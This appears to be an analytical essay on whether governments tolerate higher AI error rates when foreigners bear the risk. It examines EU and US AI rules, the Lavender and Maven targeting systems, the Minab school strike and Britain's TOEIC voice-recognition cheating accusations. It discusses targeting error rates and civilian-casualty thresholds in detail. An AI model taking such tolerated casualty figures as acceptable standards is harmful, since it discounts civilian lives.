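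National security also covers many domestic activities. Statewatch notes that exemption from the Act depends on the system's purpose, not the agency using it, so a police force that used AI for national security would be exempt. It quotes journalists who fear that governments could use this exemption to monitor climate protests. A legal analysis on Verfassungsblog suggests that other laws, and the difficulty of separating national security from ordinary public security, may limit the exemption. Citizens therefore bear some of the risk from the national security part of the exclusion, while foreigners bear nearly all of the risk from the part that covers war.

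### American rules for civilian agencies

In the United States, the strongest evidence against a lower standard for foreigners is the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum to federal agencies, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025). It requires extra precautions for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it under conditions that reflect real use, write an impact assessment, and have the assessment reviewed by someone who did not work on the system. Afterwards, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight and, where appropriate, let the people affected appeal to a human. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system.

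The memorandum lists the AI uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. One entry covers law enforcement, including crime forecasts, facial recognition and the identification of suspects. The next covers risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter the country, including decisions on asylum and detention. Both entries trigger the same duties, though leaving out the second could have set a lower standard for foreigners.

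Neither group can rely heavily on the protection. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any requirement after finding that it would increase the overall risk or be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. Small pilot projects are exempt as long as the agency applies the precautions where practicable and lets people opt out when possible. Travellers can't easily opt out when facing a border officer, so this exemption may do more harm at the border than elsewhere. The memorandum also creates no rights for citizens or foreigners, and its wording doesn't guarantee compliance, as the immigration service's face-scanning app Mobile Fortify illustrates.

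This equal treatment does not extend to AI that forms part of a national security system. The memorandum does not cover such AI, even though its list of high-impact uses includes attacks that could seriously injure people. By law, national security systems include those for commanding troops, equipment that is integral to weapons, and systems for intelligence work. In effect, the United States requires a documented test of software that helps to refuse someone a visa, but leaves software that helps to kill someone to other policies. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the precautions for their other AI systems, although the Office of Management and Budget encourages them to comply.

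### What governs American military AI?

In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework for AI in national security systems, alongside a presidential memorandum, NSM-25. The framework banned some uses and required risk assessments and realistic tests for others. Its treatment of foreigners was mixed. One ban stopped agencies from tracking people solely for exercising rights under the Constitution and American law, such as free speech. This gave little protection to foreigners abroad, who have no rights under the Constitution, as the Supreme Court held in 2020.

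Other bans mainly protected foreigners. Agencies could not let AI make the final decision on a person's immigration status, including asylum. They could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only with rigorous testing and close review by trained staff. The second rule directly requires reliability where the potential victims are overwhelmingly foreign, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a government simply ignores errors abroad.

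The framework has almost certainly lapsed. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which, according to Executive Gov, rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The framework was guidance of this kind. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the new policy as speeding up the adoption of AI while ensuring that systems in the field are "robust, steerable, controllable". These goals are less specific than a ban on untested casualty estimates.

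The government was in a hurry and removed protections for Americans as well as foreigners. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, complains that the memorandum gives only "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties, which belong first of all to Americans. Foreigners abroad lose more because fewer other laws protect them.

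M-25-21 refers agencies to an older policy for weapons, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test autonomous weapons in realistic conditions and against an adversary who adapts. Senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before development and again before use. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in an urgent military need, and certain systems that defend bases and ships from sudden attack are exempt.

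The directive aims to reduce "unintended engagements", which it defines as force against people or objects that the operators did not mean to target, including excessive harm to civilians. This definition covers an Afghan farmer as much as an American soldier, so the text does not give foreigners less protection. It also sets no maximum error rate for anyone. Because the directive regulates weapons, it has little bearing on decision-support software that recommends a target for a pilot to bomb. The relevant standards for those strikes are the rules on how certain a commander must be about a target.

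### Whose accidents count?

The armed forces do use numbers when they assess accidents. Under the American military's standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882, engineers rate each hazard by severity and probability. The 2012 edition, 882E, puts any hazard that could kill someone in the highest severity category. If the chance of such an accident over the life of an item is one in a thousand or more, the risk is "high", and only a top acquisition official can accept it. The lowest probability level for a hazard that hasn't been eliminated is a chance below one in a million.

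These figures are far stricter than anything in the rules on targeting, so a reader might suspect that the military is careful only when its own people are at risk. The standard's text partly supports this suspicion. Its stated aim is to protect "personnel" from accidental death and injury, and equipment from damage. Before an official accepts a serious or high risk, a representative of the system's users, usually the troops, has to agree, but nobody represents the people who live where the system will operate.

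But the standard's definition of a mishap covers any unintentional death and does not mention nationality. If a missile's guidance fails and it lands on a foreign village, that is a mishap. It is less clear whether the definition applies when a missile works perfectly but hits a farmer whom target recognition software labelled as a fighter. A safety engineer could reasonably conclude that this was not a mishap, because someone decided to launch the missile and it hit the person they had chosen. One could also argue that the death was unintentional, because nobody wanted to kill a farmer, and that the hazard analysis should therefore cover the software.

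The standard probably does protect mainly a force's own people, because they spend the most time near the force's equipment and because misidentification fits the standard's idea of an accident badly. But the second reason depends on whether the error is a mechanical failure or a mistaken judgment, so an American soldier whom the software mistook for an enemy would have the same problem as the farmer.

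### Where the law does name foreigners

American surveillance law explicitly distinguishes between Americans and foreigners, which the AI rules mostly do not. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without an individual warrant. The government may not use it to deliberately target Americans anywhere, or anyone inside the United States. "Americans" here includes permanent residents, so some foreigners are protected too.

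The law affects which errors the government looks for. Before choosing a target under Section 702, analysts must reasonably believe that the person is a foreigner outside the United States. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported on a government review of how often the National Security Agency got this wrong. In 0.4% of the agency's targeting decisions over one year, the person using the account was an American or was in the United States. This error rate was properly measured, but it covers only mistakes about whether the target was a foreigner abroad. It doesn't measure how many of the foreigners targeted turned out to have nothing to do with terrorism, espionage or anything else of interest.

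Foreigners do have some protection. Analysts must explain what intelligence they expect to obtain from each foreign target, and a 2022 presidential order recognises that everyone has privacy interests, whatever their nationality. Still, Section 702 is better evidence than anything in the AI Act that written rules protect foreigners less, because it allows the same agency to collect the same kind of data with the same technology under different rules for different people. But it predates modern AI, and it governs whose messages the state may collect, not how accurate the software that reads them must be.

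### The dispute over the Pentagon's contracts

The same distinction appeared in a public dispute over AI contracts in early 2026. The Department of War's January memorandum, which warned commanders against moving too slowly, also ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic, whose model Claude the department was already using, refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

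Anthropic gave different reasons for the two restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that mass surveillance at home was incompatible with democratic values, but he supported lawful foreign intelligence. His objection on weapons was that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets on their own, and he said Anthropic would not supply a product that put America's soldiers and civilians at risk. He did not mention foreign civilians when describing that risk, although they would be the most likely victims of such a weapon's mistakes and the restriction would have protected them too.

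Pentagon officials replied that they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which they said was already illegal, or in weapons without human involvement. They objected to letting a private company decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. The department cancelled its use of Claude and reached an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI said its contract protected the same principles more effectively because it would run the models on its own servers with its own safeguards. After criticism, it added wording against the intentional use of its systems for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". Its published terms on autonomous weapons relied partly on Directive 3000.09.

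All three parties therefore discussed surveillance as a danger to Americans. In *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, Irion (2026) argues that this framing "should unsettle the rest of the world". Irion, a law professor in Amsterdam, had warned in 2009 that American constitutional law protected domestic communications but left international ones exposed. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures confirmed that the American government was collecting foreigners' data on a large scale. AI makes it possible to analyse far more of this data, and Irion sees no national or international rule that would stop the American military from doing so. Irion also doubts that a contract could restrain the military, and thinks only limits built into the model would be reliable.

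NSPM-11 has since barred companies from disabling AI systems that the military depends on, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. A supplier that discovered a breach of its contract terms could still complain or go to court, but it could not switch the model off.

Irion is right that foreigners were left out, but the dispute is weaker evidence about reliability than it first appears. The surveillance restriction concerned what the Pentagon could do with AI, so using a perfectly accurate system for that surveillance would have breached it just as badly. Someone who values foreigners equally could also have reason to worry more about surveillance at home, because a government can arrest its own residents and use what it learns about them to stay in power. But the American government can also bomb people abroad or refuse them entry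 based on what it collects, and for those people a wrong match may matter more than the loss of privacy. None of the contract terms that the companies discussed in public limited how often wrong matches could happen.

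## What error rates have armed forces accepted in targeting?

The law of war sets no maximum error rate for targeting. It requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to confirm that a target is military, and if they are in doubt about a building that civilians normally use, such as a school, they must presume that it is civilian. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains that what is feasible depends on the time and resources available, and that the United States regards a mistaken attack as lawful if the commander's belief was reasonable and in good faith. The presumption rules out attacking when there is a 50% chance that the building is military, but it doesn't specify whether a 70% or 95% chance is enough.

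The United States has at times adopted a stricter policy. Under guidance that President Barack Obama approved in 2013, strikes outside active war zones required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The guidance did not define "near certainty" as a probability. President Donald Trump loosened the rule for Somalia in 2017. After returning to office in 2025, he again lifted restrictions on strikes outside declared combat zones, according to DeCamp's *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026).

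Nearly everyone the "near certainty" rule protected was a foreigner, which is some evidence that the government gave weight to foreigners' lives. American forces could strike with less certainty in Afghanistan than in Somalia, although civilians in both countries were foreigners. But a fighter left alive in Afghanistan was more likely to kill an American soldier, so the difference fits the greater harm from missed targets better than it fits a lower value placed on foreigners' lives.

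Neither the law nor these policies reveal how often targeting software is wrong. The best-known estimate comes from anonymous Israeli officers.

### Lavender's 10%

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazine +972, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about software that the military used in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The officers said the software, called Lavender, gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned which features known members shared and looked for them in everyone else. The commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit had described such a system in a 2021 book published under a pen name. The book's examples of suspicious features include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing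 phones every few months.

Officers then chose the score above which a person became a potential target. At its peak the list held 37,000 names, but one of the officers told Abraham that the number changed constantly, depending on the cutoff they chose. Elliott notes in *Expedient or Reckless?* that the unit reportedly loosened the search parameters in the first weeks of the war.

The 10% error rate comes from a check about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff manually examined a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and concluded that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved general use of the list. Since the sample came from people already flagged, 90% is an estimate of precision, far above the 8% in the earlier example of a million people. If that 90% held for the whole list, 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were wrongly flagged.

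The same result looks much better as a share of everyone who was not a militant. Gaza had about 2.2 million inhabitants, so 3,700 wrong flags would be a false positive rate of about 0.17%, close to the 0.1% benchmark for live facial recognition in England and Wales. A wrong flag from a police camera usually leads to officers questioning someone in the street, whereas the officers in Abraham's report were approving bombings. Under the formula for the decision threshold, such different consequences should have led to very different standards.

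Because of sampling error alone, the true number of errors could be much higher or lower than 3,700. If the staff checked 300 people and found 30 errors, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people on the full list.

A larger problem is that the staff had no independent way to confirm who was a militant. They were checking intelligence against other intelligence, so a mistaken informant or a misattributed phone could have misled both the software and the person checking it. The officers said Lavender's typical mistakes included flagging relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. A careful analyst might catch these mistakes, but might miss them when looking at the same phone records as the software.

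The check also defined errors loosely. It counted a result as correct if the person was affiliated with Hamas, which governed Gaza and employed its police and rescue workers. Someone who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training data treated some civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. Under the law of war, such workers are normally civilians. The check could therefore have counted a rescue worker as a correct result even if that worker was an unlawful target. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* describes Lavender as wrong in about 10% of cases "even by its own lax criteria".

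An error rate measured at one threshold also may not apply to a list made at another. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of the 20,000 highest-scoring people were militants, and that the army then lowered the threshold and added 17,000 people, of whom 70% were militants. The list would contain 2,000 errors from the first group and 5,100 from the second, so about 19% of it would be wrong.

Finally, the 10% counts only errors in identifying people. The army often bombed the people on the list at home, using separate software to alert officers when a target entered the house. Some of Abraham's sources said that the target had sometimes left by the time the bomb fell. Such a strike would have killed only his family or neighbours, but it would not count towards the 10% if Lavender had identified him correctly.

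### Twenty seconds of review

The officers told Abraham that they spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. At that speed, one officer working eight hours a day could have approved all 37,000 names in about five weeks.

This check would have removed women whom Lavender had flagged by mistake, but not a policeman, a militant's brother or a man whose second-hand phone had once belonged to a militant. If most of the wrongly flagged people were men, the check would have improved precision only slightly.

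The Israeli military disputes this account. In a statement that Elliott quotes, it called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. Two Israeli legal scholars, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, say software recommendations are only a preliminary step, and that senior intelligence officers and legal advisers then examine the target and sometimes reject it.

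Elliott, a war crimes researcher, thinks both accounts could be true, because the military may have described how the process should work while the officers described how it worked in the first weeks. He notes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20 seconds. The air force reported hitting 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of bombing, or 36 an hour. Elliott guesses that about ten military lawyers were on duty at any time, in which case each would have had about 17 minutes to review a target.

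That is 50 times as long as 20 seconds, but Elliott doubts that it is long enough for careful review. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied to the article that the law doesn't require a lawyer to look at every target, and that good commanders make many of these decisions themselves. Cox also warned against relying on unnamed sources. That warning is fair, though the military could answer the sources by publishing its own error rate and average review time. The officers' account is still the most detailed evidence available, and they spoke against the interest of the institution they served.

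### How many bystanders were acceptable?

The limits on civilian deaths probably mattered more than the software's accuracy. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the same investigation, the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. Abraham's sources said it accepted more than 100 for some senior commanders.

Suppose the army bombed ten people from the list, the software was right about nine of them, and each strike killed 15 bystanders. The strikes would have killed 151 civilians, made up of 150 bystanders and one misidentified man. A perfect version of Lavender would have spared that man and the 15 people around him, reducing civilian deaths by only about a tenth, to 135.

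The army cannot have reached these limits every time. Killing fifteen bystanders for each of the 37,000 names would have meant 555,000 deaths, about a quarter of Gaza's population. The magazine +972 reported that more than 34,000 Palestinians, including fighters, had been killed in the first six and a half months of the war.

Still, the ceiling shows how many civilian deaths the army was prepared to accept. If killing one junior operative saved one Israeli life, accepting 15 civilian deaths for each operative implies a discount weight below 0.067, and accepting 20 implies a weight below 0.05. If the army had to kill ten junior operatives to save one Israeli, the weight at 15 deaths per operative would be below 0.007. The first two figures fall within the range that the American survey answers implied, and the third falls below it.

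However, nationality alone cannot explain these limits. Abraham's sources said that before the war the army had not authorised any civilian deaths in strikes on low-ranking militants, and people in Gaza were just as foreign to Israel then. The attack of 7 October 2023 changed how dangerous a missed militant seemed, and very likely also how much Israelis cared about people in Gaza. We cannot tell from the limits how much each change contributed.

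### What does Maven's 60% measure?

The main American system, the Maven Smart System, began as Project Maven, a Pentagon programme founded in 2017 to apply AI to drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. Its image recognition detects objects such as vehicles, people and buildings, whereas Lavender judges whether a person is a militant. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a yellow box appears around a potential target in live video, the operator selects it, and the software ranks the aircraft or weapons that could hit it by distance, fuel and time to strike. The operator can then order the strike in the same program and watch the result. The data company Palantir supplies most of the platform, which also includes language models that answer questions about the battlefield.

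In the most widely quoted figures, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. Livingstone (2026) reports these figures in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, using Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg article. The journalist Katrina Manson, author of *Project Maven* (2026), found that the first models were even worse, detecting fewer than 30% of objects in unfamiliar terrain and at times fewer than 10%.

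It is unclear what these percentages mean for civilians. If 60% is a detection rate, Maven found 60 of every 100 tanks and missed 40. These false negatives mostly endanger the army using the system. The rate would not include tractors that Maven mistook for tanks, however many there were. If 60% is instead the share of yellow boxes with the right label, 40% of the boxes were wrong, and some of those errors could have led to attacks on civilians if nobody had caught them.

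Maven's lower detection rate also matters less if analysts work alongside it. If both figures are detection rates, and people and software miss objects independently of each other, analysts alone would miss 16% of objects, and both together would miss 40% of that 16%, or about 6%. Adding Maven would therefore raise the detection rate from 84% to almost 94%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because camouflage and bad weather make objects harder for both people and software to detect. There would be no gain if the army used Maven to replace analysts.

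Much of the attraction of AI targeting systems seems to be that they replace staff. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American army corps using the Maven Smart System needed about 20 people to match the performance of the Iraq War's most efficient targeting cell, which had more than 2,000. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". But the exercises measured productivity. To support the claim about rigor and judgment, the Pentagon would need to show that the smaller team made no more mistakes than the larger one.

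The accuracy figures are old by the standards of AI, and CSIS says that the platform has improved dramatically since the exercises. The newer published figures measure speed and use rather than accuracy. An unnamed official told Manson that image recognition had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it five times faster again. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users had passed 100,000 by September 2026, up from about 20,000 in May 2025. Over the same period, the Pentagon was slow to hire people to oversee AI. Congressional auditors found that its office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

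Even a perfect vehicle detector could lead forces to attack the wrong people. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by the casualty-monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two friends of the survivor, a man named Barakat, and tore off his arm. Barakat said the three were on their way home from work at an olive press, but the American military rejected his claim. If his story is true, an accuracy test would still have counted Maven's detection as a success, because there was a vehicle.

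### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven reached Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi compared the two years before its arrival with the two years after, using Airwars records of alleged American strikes and the harm local sources attribute to them. The table uses figures from Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and adds deaths per strike.

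| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the greater number of strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 came from more frequent bombing and about 19 from more deaths per strike.

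The rise in harm per strike could be due to chance. The rates of one in seven and one in five represent about nine of 64 strikes and about 31 of 153. If the underlying risk had not changed, a gap this large would still appear roughly a quarter of the time. Deaths per strike vary even more, because one strike can kill many people.

Looser rules are a more obvious explanation than Maven. In March 2017 Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", so strikes there no longer needed near certainty that civilians would be safe. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. These changes could raise both the number of strikes and the harm from each, with or without AI. The looser rules were already in force for roughly the last eight months before Maven arrived, so the comparison doesn't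 cleanly separate the two sets of rules.

Shabibi acknowledges the other causes and says the matter can't be settled because the Pentagon discloses too little about which strikes used AI. The investigation's more cautious conclusion, that there is no evidence from Somalia that Maven reduced civilian harm, is well supported.

The figures also suggest that "near certainty" may guarantee little. If being nearly certain means being wrong at most one time in twenty, civilians should have been harmed in at most about three of the first 64 strikes. Airwars recorded harm in around nine. This is only a rough check, because some of those strikes came after the rule had changed and some of the local reports may be false.

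Manson's interviews contain more direct evidence about attitudes. Maven's developers trained its first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, and Manson writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high". This is close to an admission that the military tolerated more error where mistakes would cause it less trouble. But the comparison is with Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan, where the likely victims were also foreigners. The difference was that fewer journalists, politicians and American soldiers were paying attention to Somalia.

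Even less information is available now, because US Africa Command stopped publishing its casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. American forces launched a record 124 strikes in Somalia that year and at least 104 more by the end of November 2026 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*). Together, that is about one and a half times as many as in the two years after Maven arrived.

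### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the death toll at 182.

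The school building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Between 2013 and 2016, it was fenced off from the base and gained its own entrances, a sports field and brightly painted walls, all visible in commercially available satellite images. The Defense Intelligence Agency's database still listed the building as part of the base. According to Just Security, officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly used the listing to set the coordinates without checking whether it was current.

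One analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool with no connection to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

Accounts of AI's role have changed. In March, Semafor's *Humans—not AI—are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people rather than software. It noted that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, while the naval base was a fixed site the military had known about for years. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review later told Bloomberg that Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended for the first day, and that some staff trusted its recommendations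 too much. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that some had expected Maven to flag the outdated intelligence, which it did not do. The article's headline mentions only AI, but the reviewers also blamed old data and staff cuts.

Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a feature that checks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, which nobody seriously disputes. But a person who approves a target because the software recommended it may add very little protection.

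The most serious allegation, reported for CNN in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, is that senior commanders bypassed alerts that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts were built into the platform on which the Pentagon develops targets. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that staff were waiting for Maven to warn them, though the two accounts may refer to different programs or people. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders knew that the risk of error was unusually high and accepted it.

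They also had fewer people to catch mistakes. Under Hegseth, the Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No specialist in civilian harm looked at the school before the strike. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Had the remaining team member tried to check them all that day without a break, each would have received 86 seconds. (Some of the targets must have been on file for longer, so a team of ten could have started earlier.)

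These cuts are better evidence than the mistake itself that the government gives little weight to foreigners. Stale data can mislead even an army that cares a great deal about civilians. But that team's job was to protect civilians where American forces fight, and nearly all of them are foreigners. The government removed a safeguard whose loss would barely affect its own citizens.

The strike also shows that an error rate per target doesn't reflect how much harm each error does. If the school had been the only mistake among the first 1,000 targets, the error rate would have been 0.1%. The rate would have been the same if the only mistake had been a strike on an empty warehouse that the military mistook for a barracks, even though the strike on the school killed 123 children.

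The Pentagon has been slow to establish what happened. According to Cohen, its investigator submitted a report in April, but by early July Central Command was still holding it and nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. An official told CNN that the internal investigation was meant to replace that review. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had published neither its findings nor a release date. The United Nations mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but according to Just Security, a genuine mistake would not be one because a war crime requires intent. Just Security and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) both find it difficult to reconcile the use of data that were years out of date with the duty to do everything feasible.

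### Could AI reduce civilian harm?

More AI could arguably have helped at Minab. Some targeting experts suggested after the strike that a program could have compared the target list with public maps and flagged the school for a person to review. According to Semafor, Reuters found that even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Such a check takes little effort, and software would not skip it because of fatigue or time pressure, as a person might. Palantir's new feature appears to run a similar check.

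People also make these mistakes without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners had relied on an outdated map. Before Maven, some drones filmed around the clock, recording footage that nobody ever watched. An analyst with time to watch more of that footage may notice the children in a courtyard. Cox similarly argues, in discussing Gaza, that an army could use such technology because it wants to choose its targets more carefully.

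All of this shows how AI could help, but evidence that it has helped is much harder to find. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians, but this is a supplier's claim rather than a measured result. The exercises that CSIS cites measured staff numbers and speed, and the Somalia records show no improvement.

Any improvement per strike also has to outweigh the growth in the number of strikes. CSIS calls the first day's 1,000 targets in Iran a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System. An army that attacks ten times as many targets must cut civilian harm per strike by 90% to keep the total the same. If it only halved the harm per strike, there would be five times as many victims.

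Without AI, the army might still have attacked the known bases on its list, only more slowly, and a faster campaign might end the war sooner. It is less plausible that the army would have attacked the same targets without Lavender, which was meant to add names that analysts had not found. A faster campaign also leaves less time to catch mistakes that endanger civilians. An extra week might have been enough for somebody to notice that the base in Minab had a playground.

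The Pentagon could test part of the argument by giving old target files, including those behind known mistakes such as Minab, to two groups of analysts, one with the software and one without, and counting how many civilian sites each group approves as targets. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for real strikes because the Pentagon rarely reveals which ones involved AI.

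## What error rates have been accepted at borders and in immigration cases?

Immigration errors are recorded better than mistaken air strikes, because the people affected usually survive and some go to court. The best-documented case began in 2014, when Britain used voice recognition to accuse tens of thousands of foreigners, mostly students, of cheating in an English test.

### The English test

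Many foreigners who wanted to study in Britain had to pass an approved English test, such as the Test of English for International Communication (TOEIC), run by the American non-profit Educational Testing Service (ETS). In February 2014 the BBC showed organised fraud at two test centres, where stand-ins took the speaking test for candidates. ETS then ran voice recognition software over its recordings to find voices that appeared under more than one name, since such a voice probably belonged to a professional stand-in.

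According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019), the software flagged 58,464 of 66,471 tests, or 88%. Two trained listeners checked each flagged test and confirmed 58% of the flags. ETS classed 33,663 British tests as "invalid", meaning it considered the cheating certain. It classed another 22,476 as "questionable" and cleared 2,222.

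The Home Office cancelled the visas of people with invalid results. People with questionable results kept theirs but had to resit the test and attend an interview if they wanted an extension. Having two thresholds made sense because an honest student who resits the test loses an afternoon and pays a fee, while one whose visa is cancelled can lose their degree and their right to stay in the country.

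The Home Office, however, had little idea how accurate the "certain" classifications were. ETS had never used voice recognition on this test, and it ran no pilot and had no control group. Five civil servants flew to the United States to hear how the process worked and listen to a few recordings, but none had expertise in the technology. For two years the department cancelled visas without asking an independent expert whether the method was reliable. By contrast, the Israeli army checked several hundred of the names Lavender had selected before it approved general use of the list.

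The error rate later became the subject of a long dispute, with estimates ranging from under 1% to 30%. The two ends of that range measure different things. In 2015 an expert commissioned by the National Union of Students estimated that the software could be wrong in 1% to 20% of cases and the human listeners in up to 30%. A false accusation required both to fail. Multiplying the two worst cases gives 6%, or about 2,000 of the invalid tests, which matches the expert's own upper estimate. (The multiplication assumes that a voice that fooled the software was no more likely than any other to fool the listeners, which is optimistic.)

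| Estimate | Share of accusations that were wrong | Implied number among 33,663 invalid tests |
|---|---|---|
| Home Office's expert, 2016 | well under 1% | fewer than 340 |
| Upper Tribunal, 2022 | at most 3% | up to 1,010 |
| Student union's expert, 2015, worst case | 6% | about 2,020 |

The Home Office's expert started from an error rate of 2% in a pilot on a different ETS exam. He argued that the true rate must be far lower, because the listeners had rejected 42% of the software's matches and so must have been strict. But they may have rejected so many because the software was much less reliable on this exam than in the pilot, in which case 2% was the wrong starting point. Neither expert knew which software ETS had used or how well its listeners performed.

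A correct voice match could also incriminate an honest student if a test centre or ETS had attached a stand-in's recording to the wrong candidate. Some of the centres that handled the recordings were criminal businesses, and the audio files had no original time or location stamps. The National Audit Office describes a student whose bank records placed him in London on the day of the test, although the Home Office's letter said he had taken it in Leicester. He was told that he could still have sent a stand-in.

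There was still evidence of fraud. Candidates with invalid results had implausibly high marks, while the marks of those ETS cleared resembled those in similar exams, and 25 organisers were convicted. The National Audit Office concluded that there had been cheating on a large scale, but that nobody could say accurately how many innocent people had been affected.

### Twelve years of appeals

Official counts differ on how many people the department's response affected. The High Court's *Hossain & Ors v The Home Office* (2026) refers to more than 40,000 cases in which the government cancelled or refused permission to stay. By March 2019, the authorities had forcibly removed about 2,500 people who had taken the test, and about 7,200 had left voluntarily, some perhaps for other reasons. DW reports that Jaspal Nagpal lost his visa and university place a few months into his course, then spent years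 fighting the accusation without the right to work or study.

The result was hard to contest. Many of the accused could appeal only after leaving Britain, until judges ruled in December 2017 that appeals from abroad gave too little protection. ETS did not release the recordings at first, and later supplied short clips rather than the original files.

People with invalid or questionable results won about 40% of the appeals that reached a first hearing. Many won on other grounds, such as having a British child, so this is not an error rate. The Home Office analysed only the first 385 appeals it lost. In 17% of them the tribunal found that the person had not cheated, and in another 57% it found cheating unproven. If the 17% had held for all 2,664 appeals won by people with invalid results, tribunals would have cleared about 450 people. That is more than the Home Office's expert thought had been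 wrongly accused in total, and most of the accused never had a hearing. The actual number cleared is probably lower, because family grounds became more important over time.

The courts became more favourable to the Home Office as it produced more evidence. In 2016 the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, found "multiple frailties" in the voice evidence and held that it was only just strong enough to require an answer from the accused. In 2022 the tribunal called the evidence "amply sufficient" to prove cheating unless something credible contradicted it, and saw no proper basis for putting the false positive rate above 3%. The Home Office responded that it saw no need for major change in its approach.

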